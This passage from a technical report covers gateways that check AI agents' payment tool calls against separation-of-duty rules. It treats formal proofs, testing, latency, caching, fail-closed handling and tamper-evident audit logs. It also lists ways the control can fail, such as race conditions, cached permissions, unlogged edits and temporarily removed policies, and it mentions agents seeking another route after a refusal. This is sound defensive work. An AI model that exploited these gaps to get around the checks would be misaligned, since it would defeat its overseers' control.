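With the same test added to `own_invoice.cedar`, the proof succeeds again. But Alice's agent can now pay any invoice that lacks the record, including one she entered. The property was too weak, because it covered only invoices with a known enterer. The company should instead prove that every payment Cedar allows has a recorded enterer who differs from the payer. It can write this limit as a reference policy:

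```cedar
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) when {
  resource has entered_by &&
  principal.acts_for != resource.entered_by
};
```

The tool's `implies` command checks whether the reference policy allows everything the live policies allow. Here the check would fail and return a counterexample, such as an accounts payable agent acting for Alice on an invoice with no `entered_by`. The proof succeeds with the safer forbid policy, which applies *unless* `entered_by` exists and names somebody else.

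A policy set that refuses every payment would also pass all these checks, so the company also needs a reference policy for payments that must go through, such as Bob's payment of a small invoice that Alice entered and Carol approved. Running `implies` with the files in the opposite order checks that the live policies allow those payments.

AWS runs Cedar's analysis automatically when a customer attaches policies to its agent gateway, and rejects policy sets with problems such as impossible conditions or a permit that a forbid cancels out. These general checks don't use the company's conflict matrix, so a policy that lets Alice pay her own invoices could pass them. Comparing the old and new policy sets can help, because an edit that looks stricter may allow more. In AWS's example, adding a second condition to an `unless` clause narrowed the exception, so the permit covered more orders.

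### From one request to every run

The solver's proof covers only a single request and the facts supplied with it. If the gateway supplies "bob" as the person who entered INV-7, the policy allows Alice to pay it without contradicting the proof, even if she entered it herself on Monday.

Induction extends the proof to whole runs. Let *H*ₙ be the history after *n* actions. A history is clean if nobody in it has performed two conflicting duties on the same object.

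1. The starting history, *H*₀, is clean.
2. Suppose *H*ₙ is clean and another call arrives. If the engine refuses it, the history stays the same. If the engine allows it, the solver's proof guarantees that the responsible human has no conflicting duty on that object, so *H*ₙ₊₁ is clean too.

Every later history is therefore clean, however many agents and sessions are involved. Muruaga's proof about prohibited pairs is similar, but here the solver checks that the actual policies meet the second step's requirements.

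That step requires a proof for each tool. A proof about release_payment alone would not rule out Alice's agent paying INV-5, which Bob entered, and then calling enter_invoice to change its amount. Each conflict needs two proofs, one for each order, so the company's four conflicts need eight. On eight example applications, Torlak measured median times below 20 milliseconds to generate a query and 40 milliseconds to solve it, so the company could run all eight proofs whenever a policy changes.

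The induction also makes several assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The starting history is clean | Alice entered and paid an invoice before the company installed the gateway |
| The history contains every relevant action | Alice corrects INV-7 on an ERP screen, and nothing copies the change to the history |
| Checking and recording form one indivisible step | Two of Alice's sub-agents enter and pay INV-7 at the same moment |
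| Identities and duties are correct | Alice has two accounts that look like two people, or a tool has the wrong duty |
| Every policy version passes the proofs | Somebody removes the forbid policy for an hour to clear a backlog |

Restoring the forbid policy after that hour does not remove violations already in the history. Adding a conflict to the matrix causes a similar problem, because old invoices may already break the new rule. The company can exclude those invoices from the property, but it should list them separately for review. It should do the same with approved exceptions, such as Alice's temporary permission to approve and release small payments while Bob is on leave.

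### Testing sequences and past payments

A model checker can test the assumption about checking and recording. An engineer writes a small model of the gateway, the history and a few agents, and the checker explores every order in which their steps can happen.

Suppose two conflicting calls each read the history, get a decision and record the action. Their six steps can interleave in 20 ways. In 18 of them, each call reads the history before the other has recorded its action, so both go through. The other two orders, in which one call finishes before the other starts, are safe, and a lock allows only those. Three such calls have 1,680 possible orders, so engineers usually keep these models small. The result applies only to the model, and the gateway's code may behave differently.

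Replaying past transactions uses the company's actual data, so it can reveal invoices that break the schema, or a policy that would have stopped half of last month's legitimate payments. A solver can't find these problems, because it has no data on which requests are common or what the ERP system contains. But a replay can miss a loophole that nobody has used yet, and it can't reproduce what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

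### Testing policies in Rego

Cutler and colleagues expected a comparable analyser for Rego to be difficult to build, because no program can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. Rego forbids recursion, but the general question is still undecidable because policies can combine `not` with searches through lists of any length. Palumbo and colleagues note that analysis of recursive Datalog policies can find contradictory or redundant rules but is not always complete. *RegoMender* (2026) describes the usual checks on Rego policies as linting (a search for suspicious code), compilation, tests and compliance checks.

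Property-based testing comes closest to the solver's approach. A developer states a property, and a testing library generates many random cases and runs them through the real engine. For the safe Rego version of the invoice rule, a test using the Python library Hypothesis could look like this:

```python
people   = sampled_from(["alice", "bob", "carol"])
invoices = sampled_from(["INV-1", "INV-2"])
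entries  = lists(tuples(people, invoices), max_size=5)

@given(people, invoices, entries)
def test_invoice_rule(payer, invoice, history):
    recorded = any(i == invoice for _, i in history)
    own = (payer, invoice) in history
    expected = recorded and not own
    assert opa_allows_payment(payer, invoice, history) == expected
```

The lists of names are short on purpose. If the library made up a new name each time, the payer would almost never match the person who entered the invoice, and the test would rarely check the rule. Even with short lists, a test can miss an error that depends on an unusual combination of values.

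Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A program makes small changes to a correct policy, and the tests should fail each time. These changes to the safe Rego policy each need a different test:

| Change | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Delete `count(entries) > 0` | Alice may not pay an invoice with no recorded entry |
| Replace `every` with `some` | Alice may not pay an invoice that she and Bob both entered |
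| Delete the comparison of invoice numbers | Alice may pay INV-5 after entering INV-7 |
| Delete the check that the enterer is on the staff list | Alice may not pay an invoice whose enterer is `null` |

The random test above should catch all of these except the last, because it generates only valid names.

Tests that look reasonable can still catch very few errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment with an earlier system, Text2NGAC, whose developers deliberately put errors into correct access policies. The system's five tests caught 9.2% of the errors. Those policies were graphs, not Rego code, so the percentage may not apply to Rego, but a company can run the same experiment on its own tests.

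### Policies that a language model wrote

A company may ask a language model to turn its written rules into policies. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested this on 375 access requirements, drawn from a collection whose rules include separation of duty. Each model had one attempt, without feedback from a solver. A policy counted as correct only if it passed every check on what it had to allow and what it had to deny.

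| Model | Valid Cedar | Correct policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training on verified policies | 99.2% | 46.9% |

The requirements were synthetic, and the small Qwen model had been trained on others from the same domains, so these percentages may differ for a company's own rules. The gap between the columns matters more because it means a policy can pass Cedar's validator and still allow the wrong requests.

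In one of their examples, finance managers can make payments only in business hours, and each invoice must have been approved unless the manager is on the company's own network. One obvious way to write this exception, as a separate permit policy for requests from that network, also lets managers pay at night, because it removes both the restriction on hours and the need for approval.

Solver feedback can help a model correct such mistakes. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first breaks the requirements into small statements for a person or another model to approve. A model then writes the policy and repairs it using the solver's counterexamples. The result was equivalent to an independently prepared policy in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. These percentages are not comparable with those in *RAISE*,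 which used a different set of tasks.

The remaining danger is a mistake in the property or the schema. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, band members may download their album's tracks. If the schema records that someone is a band member but not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the error. A company would have the same problem if its schema recorded that Dana is a manager but not which department she manages.

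Palumbo and colleagues warn that a translation can omit a condition, misstate one or add a rule that the original text doesn't support. They check that every requirement has a corresponding rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements. Someone who knows the business should also review the property separately from the policy, because a model that writes both can make the same mistake in each, and the proof will still be valid.

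The company may not need a language model to write policies for the conflict matrix. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, the model fills in a fixed template, and an ordinary program turns it into a policy. The matrix is already structured like a template of this kind, so a short script can read each conflict and its scope and generate the forbid policies for both orders, along with the reference policies for the proofs. The accountants then only have to review the matrix, and a programmer can test the script once instead of checking every policy by hand.

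## Keeping the check fast and deciding what may be cached

Checking every tool call adds a delay to each one. The delay is usually small compared with the time the model takes, but it depends on where the engine runs and how the gateway looks up the facts for the check. If the check is slow, developers may also be tempted to reuse old decisions, which could let Alice pay an invoice that she entered after the engine made its last decision.

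The delay has up to six parts. The gateway intercepts the call, validates the agent's token, fetches the facts, waits for the engine to evaluate the policy, and writes the record. Some calls also wait for a person.

### What the published timings include

Published latencies range from a few thousandths of a millisecond to 174 ms, largely because they cover different parts of the process. At the low end, *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a gateway that made each decision in at most 0.03 ms. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) gives one of the fuller breakdowns, based on 10,000 simulated runs of a system that checks agents' changes to cloud systems.

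| Source | Time per decision | What the figure includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aiAuthZ* | 0.006–0.030 ms | Evaluation, two encrypted database writes | The model |
| Muruaga | 0.05 ms median, 0.24 ms at the 99th percentile | All six checks, on an idle laptop | Network, remote policies, writing the record to storage |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 0.19 ms median at the monitor, 0.72 ms at the agent | Evaluation and queuing, with 32 agents at once | The model and the tools |
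| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | 12.4 ms median | Fetching context 2.1, Open Policy Agent 6.8, consistency check 2.3, hashing and record 1.2 | Any wait for a person |
| *Before the Tool Call*, remote | 53 ms median | Identity lookup 20, evaluation 15, signing 10, HTTP 8 | The agent's network trip, a 9 ms log write |
| *Before the Tool Call*, local | 174 ms median | Starting a Python process | Network |

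The local engine in the last row saved no time by avoiding the network, because each decision had to start a new process. Jing also found that start-up took most of the time in short calls. The engine should therefore stay running between decisions. The *aiAuthZ* figure needs care because two writes that finish in 0.03 ms have probably not reached a disk. A crash could lose them, and a reservation on INV-7 has to survive a crash.

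Speed differences between policy languages matter less than they seem to. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues found Cedar about 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, with all data already in memory. On a document-sharing example with 50 users, groups, documents and folders, the median times were 0.005 ms for Cedar, 0.219 ms for OpenFGA and 0.676 ms for Rego. Over 30 calls, Rego would take about 20 ms longer than Cedar. Those tests used Cedar 3.0.1 and Rego 0.61.0, whereas *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) used Cedar's command-line tool 4.13.0 and Open Policy Agent 1.21.2.

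Newer measurements suggest that the software around the engine affects speed more than the choice of policy language does. *Agent Control Protocol* timed Open Policy Agent 1.15.2 at about 0.016 ms per decision. *ARCADE* (Yelisetty, Sural and Nagarakatte, 2026) connected MySQL and PostgreSQL to Cedar running as a separate HTTP service, and a decision took about 1.6 ms. Cedar, supposedly the faster language, was about 100 times slower there, though the policies and machines also differed. In *Beyond Policy Engines*, a Python program filtered the records and worked out which approvals still counted before Cedar ran, so timing Cedar alone would leave out that work.

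The number of policies can also affect how long a check takes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) tested an engine that reads its policies one after another, with the matching policy last. The median time rose from 0.06 ms with 10 policies to 17.2 ms with 5,000. Cedar indexes its policies, and in Yelisetty and colleagues' test its time stayed at 1.6 ms from 10 policies to 10,000. Four conflicts need only a few policies, but a company that generated one for every pair of SAP transaction codes would notice the difference between the two engines.

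Checks that use a language model as the judge take much longer. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) puts them at 150 to 500 ms, compared with less than 1 ms for its other checks on a local tool call. In Jing's prompt experiment, each model decision also cost 22 cents on average.

### A budget for a 30-call task

Suppose Bob's agent makes 30 tool calls while processing a batch of invoices. The model takes 3 seconds to write each call and the tool takes 0.3 seconds to run, so the task lasts 99 seconds without checks. The local policy engine runs beside the gateway, and the remote one belongs to an outside service.

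| Part of one decision | Local engine | Remote engine |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept the call and pass it on | 0.5 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Validate the token | 0.1 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Fetch the facts from the ERP system and the history | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Evaluate the policy and return the answer | 0.1 ms | 93 ms |
| Write the reservation | 9 ms | 9 ms |
| **One decision** | **about 20 ms** | **about 113 ms** |
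| **30 decisions** | **0.6 s** | **3.4 s** |
| **Added to the task** | **0.6%** | **3.4%** |

The interception time is the difference between Palumbo and colleagues' two medians, and the token time is the signature check in *Authenticated Workflows*. The remote evaluation and the write come from *Before the Tool Call*, with 40 ms added for the network. The 10 ms for facts is a guess, and a slow ERP system could easily take ten times as long. A company should measure that time before it works on the engine.

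Waiting for a person's approval adds far more delay than anything else. If Dana takes ten minutes to approve one payment, the wait is six times as long as the rest of the task. The agent can work on other invoices in the meantime, so the wait delays that payment more than the batch.

Refusals cost more than decisions do, because the model has to read the refusal and write another call. At 3 seconds, one extra model call takes as long as 150 local decisions. This helps explain why Palumbo and colleagues measured decisions in under a millisecond but much larger changes in average task time:

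| Tasks | Without FORGE | With FORGE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 63.8 s | 63.6 s | 0% |
| Airline customer service | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | +5% |
| Drug-safety questions | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | +13% |
| AgentDojo, provenance policy | 5.9 s | 7.7 s | +30% |
| AgentDojo, information-flow policy | 5.9 s | 10.2 s | +72% |
| Emailing summaries of files, some secret | 5.3 s | 11.1 s | +109% |

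In a recorded sample of the airline tasks, 128 sessions requested 998 decisions, about eight each. At 0.72 ms per decision, this adds about 6 ms to a session, almost none of the 3.6 seconds in the table. On AgentDojo, the provenance policy raised the median time by only about 6%, so the 30% rise in the average probably comes from a minority of runs that became much longer. Telling the agent what to do next when a call is refused will usually save more time than using a faster engine.

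### How the history slows the lookup

Many benchmarks start with an empty history, so they don't show how checks slow down as the log grows. Jing's system originally took 4 to 6 ms per check on an empty log, but it read the whole log for each lookup, so the time grew with every action. A system making a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 lines within a month or two. At that size, finding a newly issued credential took 163.83 ms. Jing changed the search to read backwards from the end in blocks and stop at the first match, which cut the time to 0.83 ms. Finding the oldest record became only about three times faster, going from 676 to 228 ms.

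That change would do little for the invoice rule. When Bob asks to pay INV-7, the gateway has to establish that he did *not* enter it. If he didn't, a backwards search reads the entire log without finding a match, so legitimate payments would be slower to check than forbidden ones. Jing also warns that anyone able to trigger lookups of very old records could deliberately slow the system down.

The remedy is an index on the object and the human, which lets the history store directly look up *E*(Bob, INV-7), the set of duties Bob has performed on the invoice, which is empty. An ordinary database supports such an index, unlike a file of log lines.

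The same problem can arise inside the engine. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* describes a subset of Rego that evaluates in nearly constant time. This subset is for uses such as requests between services, where a decision may have to take about 1 ms or less. A rule that searches `data.history` falls outside the subset because its variable can match many records. Passing the engine only the records for INV-7 keeps the search short.

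### Which answers stay valid

Let *C*(*d*) be the set of duties that conflict with duty *d*. The conflict rule refuses *d* when human *h* has already performed one of them on object *o*:

*E*(*h*, *o*) ∩ *C*(*d*) ≠ ∅

A refusal under this rule stays correct if the history only grows, because every later version of *E*(*h*, *o*) contains the current one and the overlap therefore can't disappear. But the next action may create an overlap and make an earlier permission wrong. Suppose the engine allows Bob to pay INV-7 at 10:00, and at 10:01 his agent corrects the amount instead of paying. *E*(Bob, INV-7) now contains "enter", so a gateway that reused the 10:00 answer would let him pay an invoice he had changed.

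In practice refusals can go out of date as well, because real policies contain more than conflicts and real histories sometimes shrink:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A required fact arrives | Dana approves the payment |
| A conflict expires | Alice created supplier V-12 more than 90 days ago |
| A reservation ends without an action | Alice's correction failed, so it no longer counts |
| The policy changes | The company lets Alice release small payments while Bob is on leave |
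| A limit resets | The daily payment total returns to zero |

An outdated permission is worse than an outdated refusal because it sends money that may be impossible to recover, rather than just delaying a payment.

Reusing a stored permission safely would save little time. A gateway could do it by saving the versions of the invoice, supplier, history, policy and approval that the engine read, then checking that no version had changed and nothing had expired. But checking the versions means contacting the same systems again, so reuse would avoid only the evaluation, which takes 0.1 of the 20 ms in the local budget above.

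Wang reached a similar result with *Matoi*, which reuses its analysis of what an action would do but checks current permissions and budgets every time. In one example, an agent prepares a refund of 73 dollars under a limit of 80, and the company then lowers the limit to 40. The refund is no longer allowed, even though the analysis is still correct. With identical inputs, reusing the analysis cut the total cost by 3.49% in JavaScript and 1.79% in Python. In each language, the results for 5 of the 12 kinds of test were compatible with no saving.

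### What the gateway may keep

| Item | Rule for payments and other changes | Discard it when |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys for checking tokens | Keep | The issuer replaces or withdraws a key |
| Result of a token check | Keep only if the gateway still checks for revocation | The token expires |
| Compiled policies | Keep in memory | A new policy version arrives |
| Relationships that grant something, such as "Bob is a payment officer" | Read the latest | Not stored |
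| Relationships that exclude someone, such as "Alice entered INV-7" | Read the latest | Not stored |
| An empty search result | Never keep | Not stored |
| Approval | Read and use up in one step | Not stored |
| Refusal for a conflict | Keep for a few seconds, to absorb repeated attempts | The invoice, history or policy changes |
| Permission | Never keep | Not stored |

Empty search results are easy to overlook when deciding what to cache. Under the invoice rule, Bob can pay INV-7 because there is no record of him entering it, so caching that empty result amounts to caching a permission. For read-only tools, a company can cache relationships for up to a minute if it accepts that someone who has just lost access may keep reading for that long. This doesn't suit a Chinese Wall, where reading a file creates the conflict.

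General-purpose caches can accidentally break these rules. Yelisetty and colleagues' MySQL plugin stores decisions by user, resource, action and time, for a limited period. None of those four changes when Bob corrects INV-7, so his earlier permission would still match. Their system does clear the stored decisions and take a global lock whenever an administrator changes a policy or the data about people and objects, which is acceptable in their design because such updates are rare. If the company kept its action history in that data, however, every invoice entry would trigger the same clearing and locking.

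By default, their system also undoes a policy change if any connected database fails to confirm that it has cleared its cache. This keeps the databases consistent, but if the change removes a permission, one unreachable database leaves the old permission in force everywhere. A company that has just discovered a loophole should apply the stricter policy at once and cut off any gateway that doesn't confirm the change.

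### When the engine does not answer

If the policy check times out, the gateway has no decision and should refuse any call that performs a duty in the conflict matrix. The system in *Before the Tool Call* also denies a call when no valid decision exists. In the paper's public hacking contest, 173 of the 2,419 denials were for requests too incomplete or malformed to evaluate.

Yelisetty and colleagues deliberately cut the connection, delayed and corrupted replies, and killed the Cedar service, and none of these failures granted access. Their design makes this easy because the database calls Cedar only after its own permissions have denied a request, so an error leaves that denial in place. This design could not enforce the invoice rule on an account that already had permission to add payments, because the database would accept Alice's payment without calling Cedar.

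The time limit should be well above the normal range. In *Before the Tool Call*, 99% of remote decisions finished within 77 ms, so half a second leaves room for the network and an occasional slow reply. The drawback of a much longer limit is that the gateway holds the lock on the invoice while it waits. Asking the engine again is safe because a decision changes nothing, whereas sending the payment again might pay twice. If an "allow" arrives after the gateway has refused the call, the gateway should discard it because the facts may have changed.

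Retries can make an overload worse. Yelisetty and colleagues' Cedar service handled 1,000 requests a second, with 99% finishing in under 15 ms. At 1,200 a second, no request failed, but the median response time jumped to 1,044 ms. A gateway with a half-second limit would have abandoned most of those requests, and retrying each one would have added more load. One retry after a short random delay is enough. Beyond 1,400 requests a second, 10.5% failed and the median fell because the failures came back quickly, so response times alone would have looked like a recovery. If each busy agent makes one call every 3.3 seconds, it would take about 3,300 of them to produce even 1,000 requests a second.

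The refusal should give a distinct reason, such as "check unavailable", so that staff know to repair the engine and the agent waits instead of looking for another way to pay. When a payment is waiting for Dana's approval, the engine has already responded, so the gateway should release the lock and apply the approval deadline instead of the engine's time limit.

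## Keeping decision logs and policy versions as audit evidence

Months after the gateway refuses to let Alice pay INV-7, an auditor will want evidence of how it treated that payment and all the others. The auditor has to establish that the company designed the rule well, that the check ran on every relevant action throughout the audit period, and that nobody could change the rule or the records unnoticed.

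### What auditors and standards require

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law from 2002, requires listed companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep their accounts reliable. Section 404(b) also requires larger companies to get an outside auditor's opinion on these controls. Auditors follow *AS 2201* (2007), a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

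The standard requires the auditor to test both a control's design and its operation. A well-designed control would prevent or detect serious errors and fraud if people operated it as intended. The conflict matrix and the solver's proofs are good evidence of the design, but they don't show that the control was operating, because somebody could have switched the gateway off.

The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough alone. With a policy engine, performing the control again means replaying a logged decision, which takes milliseconds, so an auditor could replay the decisions for all of the year's payments instead of a sample. Under the standard, auditors cannot infer that a control worked from a lack of errors in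 the accounts. If they want to rely on the control when auditing the year's accounts, they need evidence that it worked for the entire period of reliance.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Revision 5.1*, which private companies can adopt voluntarily, requires an organisation to protect its audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion (control AU-9). Under AC-5, the control on separation of duty, the people who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions.

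Jing also cites the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that only pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act.

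### A log entry for the refused payment

Suppose Alice's agent tries to pay INV-7 on Tuesday morning. Alice entered the invoice on Monday and Carol approved it. The gateway could write this entry:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-9031",
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:12:44.318Z",
  "gateway": "gw-2",
  "request": {
    "id": "r-902",
    "action": "release_payment",
    "arguments": {"invoice_id": "INV-7"}
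  },
  "human": "alice",
  "agent": "ap-agent-1",
  "session": "s-204",
  "facts": {
    "agent_teams": ["accounts-payable"],
    "invoice_version": 12,
    "amount_usd": 48000,
    "supplier": "V-3",
    "enter":   [{"human": "alice", "record": "r-881"}],
    "approve": [{"human": "carol", "record": "r-887"}]
  },
  "policy": {
    "version": "2026-11-24.1",
    "sha256": "3fd0...",
    "engine": "cedar 4.13.0"
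  },
  "deciding_rules": ["own-invoice", "payment-approval"],
  "errors": [],
  "result": "deny",
  "approval": null,
  "outcome": "not_sent",
  "previous_hash": "a41f..."
}
```

NIST requires an audit record to establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. It also suggests recording the access rules that the system applied and the individual behind a shared account. Without that individual's identity, an entry for a shared agent would not show which human was responsible.

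This payment broke two rules. Alice had entered the invoice, and nobody had approved the payment, which was above 25,000 dollars. The `approval` field is empty because the gateway never sent Dana an approval request. For Bob's later payment, the field would contain the number of Dana's approval record.

The outcome of a refused call is known when the gateway logs it. The gateway has to log a permitted payment before sending it, so it writes a second entry with the same `decision_id` to record the outcome once the ERP system replies. If the reply never arrives, staff can identify the payment to investigate by its missing second entry.

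### Replaying the decision

An auditor can check the refusal like this:

1. Confirm that nobody has altered the entry.
2. Fetch policy version 2026-11-24.1 from the archive and check that its hash matches the entry.
3. Run the same version of the engine on the saved request and facts. The result and the deciding rules should match the log.
4. Compare the saved facts with the ERP system's own records.
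5. Change "alice" to "bob" in the list of people who entered the invoice, add a valid payment approval and run the engine again. It should now allow the payment.

A replay repeats any mistake in the facts, so the comparison with the ERP system is still needed. If the gateway had wrongly supplied Bob as the person who entered INV-7, the invoice rule would not have refused Alice's payment on Tuesday or in the replay. Only the missing approval would have stopped her. Policies that read the clock also need the saved time, because otherwise every approval would appear to have expired.

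Replay is unreliable if the company did not save the facts used in the original decision. Suppose Bob properly paid INV-7 on Tuesday and added a missing tax code to the invoice on Thursday. By March, the ERP system lists Bob among the people who entered it. An auditor who replayed the decision with current data would get a refusal and suspect a violation that never happened. Worse, if the ERP system had overwritten Alice's name with Bob's, a payment she made in violation of the rule in December could pass in March.

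Logging only the refusals also prevents an auditor from finding payments that the engine wrongly allowed. If the gateway handled 10,000 payments and refused 40, any such payment would be among the 9,960 missing from the log, and replaying the 40 would only confirm that the refusals were correct. If a day had no logged refusals, the auditor could not tell whether there were no conflicts or the engine was off.

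Muruaga describes evidence records only for actions that the gateway admits. Those records cover the payments that matter most but leave out Alice's attempt. A dozen such attempts in a week might mean that an agent is badly configured or that somebody is probing the rule.

Neither kind of entry exists for a payment that bypassed the gateway. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) sets a target of no agent actions outside the log but doesn't measure whether a real system meets it. A company can count its own unlogged payments by matching the log against its bank statement.

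A daily test can show that the check was running on quiet days. The company creates a dummy invoice, has a test agent try to pay it on behalf of the person who entered it, and keeps the record of the refusal. Somebody also has to check that the test still works. In Jing's benchmark, one deliberate fault stopped taking effect after a code change, which lowered the measured share of safe failures from 87.5% to 81.2% even though the system was no less safe.

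### What the engines record

Open Policy Agent can produce a log entry for each decision. Cedar returns a response to the application, which has to build the entry itself. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists the fields on its side of this comparison:

| Needed for the audit | Open Policy Agent's log | Cedar's response |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes, as `input` | No |
| History facts | Only those in `input`, plus the results of some lookups | No |
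| Policy version | Revision of the policy bundle | No |
| Deciding rule | Identifiers of rules that succeeded, if the author assigned them | Policies that determined the answer |
| Result | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Yes | No |
| Approval reference | Only if it was in `input` | No |
| Outcome of the call | No | No |

A bundle is a package of policies and data that Open Policy Agent downloads. If the action history came in the bundle, the bundle's revision identifies it, and the auditor can replay the decision as long as the company kept that bundle. If an operator loaded the history separately, no field in the log contains it. Passing the relevant records in `input` avoids the problem.

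The list of successful rules is less useful for refusals. In the safe Rego version of the invoice rule, a refusal happens because `allow` does not succeed, so the list does not identify the condition that failed. To record that condition, the author can add a separate rule, with its own identifier, that succeeds when the payer entered the invoice.

Cedar's response identifies the forbid policies behind a refusal and reports any errors. But when Cedar loads policies from a text file, it numbers them by position unless the application assigns names. After an edit, "policy3" could refer to a different rule, so the log needs stable policy names as well as the policy version.

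Open Policy Agent's logs can also lose information by design:

- A masking rule can remove fields such as passwords. The log lists the removed fields, but if one of them was the payer's name, nobody can replay the decision.
- A drop rule discards whole entries. One of the examples in the documentation drops every request that a particular rule allowed, leaving only the refusals.
- An optional rate limit drops entries when decisions arrive too quickly.
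- The saved results of HTTP lookups disappear from an entry that is too large to upload. If the policy fetched the history over HTTP, those were the facts it used.

Open Policy Agent uploads decision log entries periodically and retries failed uploads, so a payment may go through before its entry reaches the log server. That delay is acceptable for finding faults, but the gateway should write its own entry before allowing a payment.

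### Hash-chained logs

An administrator who can edit the log could delete Alice's attempt or change the name. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both that value and its contents:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the content of entry *n*, ‖ means joining the two pieces of text, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Suppose the log has only three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

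| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carol approves INV-7 | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Alice's payment of INV-7 refused | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | Bob's payment of INV-7 allowed | 7c09 | e2b6 |

If somebody edits "Alice" to "Carol" in entry 2, its hash changes, perhaps to 51d3. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c09, so the hashes no longer match. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 then contains a hash that no remaining entry has.

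Deleting entry 3 leaves no such trace, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain that looks like a log that has not yet received a third entry. Muruaga points out that detecting the deletion requires either a copy of the latest hash kept outside the log, called an anchor, or a store that only accepts additions, and recommends both. An anchor also helps against somebody who can rewrite the whole file. That person could change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash to produce a valid chain, but its last hash would differ from the anchored one.

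The company could send the latest hash and the number of entries to its external auditor every ten minutes. An anchor of "3 entries, e2b6" would expose any of the changes above. Somebody could still remove entries written since the last anchor without being detected, so a shorter interval leaves fewer entries at risk.

A valid chain doesn't prove that its entries are true or complete. For example, if simultaneous writes lose a record before any other entry links to it, the chain remains valid.

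NIST's optional additions to AU-9 include write-once storage, a physically separate system for the log, and signed hashes. Another applies separation of duty to the log by requiring two people to authorise deleting or moving audit records.

### Refusing what cannot be logged

Muruaga's system writes the evidence before an action runs, and refuses the action if the evidence store is unreachable. If the gateway instead paid while the log was unavailable and wrote the entry later, a crash in between would leave a payment without evidence, and anyone who wanted to hide a payment could disable the log first. The gateway should also wait for the store to confirm the write, because a store that passes a connection test may still have a full disk.

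The drawback is that a logging failure stops payments. A log store that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the gateway can use either of two such stores, and they fail independently, both will be down for only about half a minute a year. In practice they may share a network or an administrator, so the real downtime will be higher. The company also has to merge the two logs afterwards without losing entries.

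If logging fails and there is no other way to log, NIST's options are a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced service. It accepts that an organisation may decide a full shutdown is not justified. Alice's company could let agents look up invoices while the log is down but stop them from entering, approving or paying any. It should also set an alert for when the disk is nearly full, since an agent stuck in a loop could fill the log with refusals and stop everyone's payments.

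### Who may change the policy

The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control, instead of repeating it each year, if they verify that the control hasn't changed and that the company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are still effective. Good version records can save audit work by helping to show that the control hasn't changed.

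The version should cover the mapping of tools to duties, the schema and the approval thresholds as well as the policies, because changing any of them can change a decision. The standard gives the example of an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. The invoice rule depends on the mapping in the same way. If somebody moved import_file from "release payment" to "update prices", agents could pay their own invoices through it while the policy's hash stayed the same.

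Jing hashes both the policy file and the program that applies it, and keeps the hashes where the agent can't write. The gateway can compare these hashes with what it has loaded, and log when each new version takes effect. The auditor can then see which rules were in force at any moment.

Changing the policy is itself a sensitive process, so different people should perform its steps:

| Duty | What the person does | Who should not do it |
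|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the change and runs the proofs | Anyone who can edit or delete the log |
| Reviewer | Checks the change against the conflict matrix | The author, or anyone whose own payments the change would allow |
| Deployer | Releases the exact version that the reviewer approved | The author or the reviewer |

The deployer can be a program, as long as neither the author nor the reviewer can alter it. The review should apply to one hash, as Dana's approval of a payment does, so any later edit needs another review. Returning to an old version also needs a new review, because the old version may contain a loophole the company has since closed.

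The deployment system should enforce these rules separately from the payment policy. If they were part of the policy they protect, a single bad change could remove them and leave later changes unguarded.

**Emergency changes.** Suppose a faulty rule blocks every payment on the day suppliers are due their money. Waiting for the usual review could take too long, but removing the rule would let Alice pay her own invoices. A safer emergency version of the policy exempts only listed invoices, names its requester and a second person who approved it, and expires after a few hours. The next day, the reviewer replays every payment made under the emergency version against the corrected normal policy and examines those it would have refused.

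An hour without the rule can count as a weakness even if nobody exploited it. PCAOB judges severity by whether the controls could reasonably have failed to catch an error and how large that error might have been. However, a single lapse doesn't automatically make a control ineffective. The replay gives the auditor evidence of the extent of the possible damage.

An urgent change that only makes the policy stricter can go live before the review. Cedar's analysis can prove that the new version doesn't allow anything the old one denied, so a mistake in the change could delay payments but not release a forbidden one.

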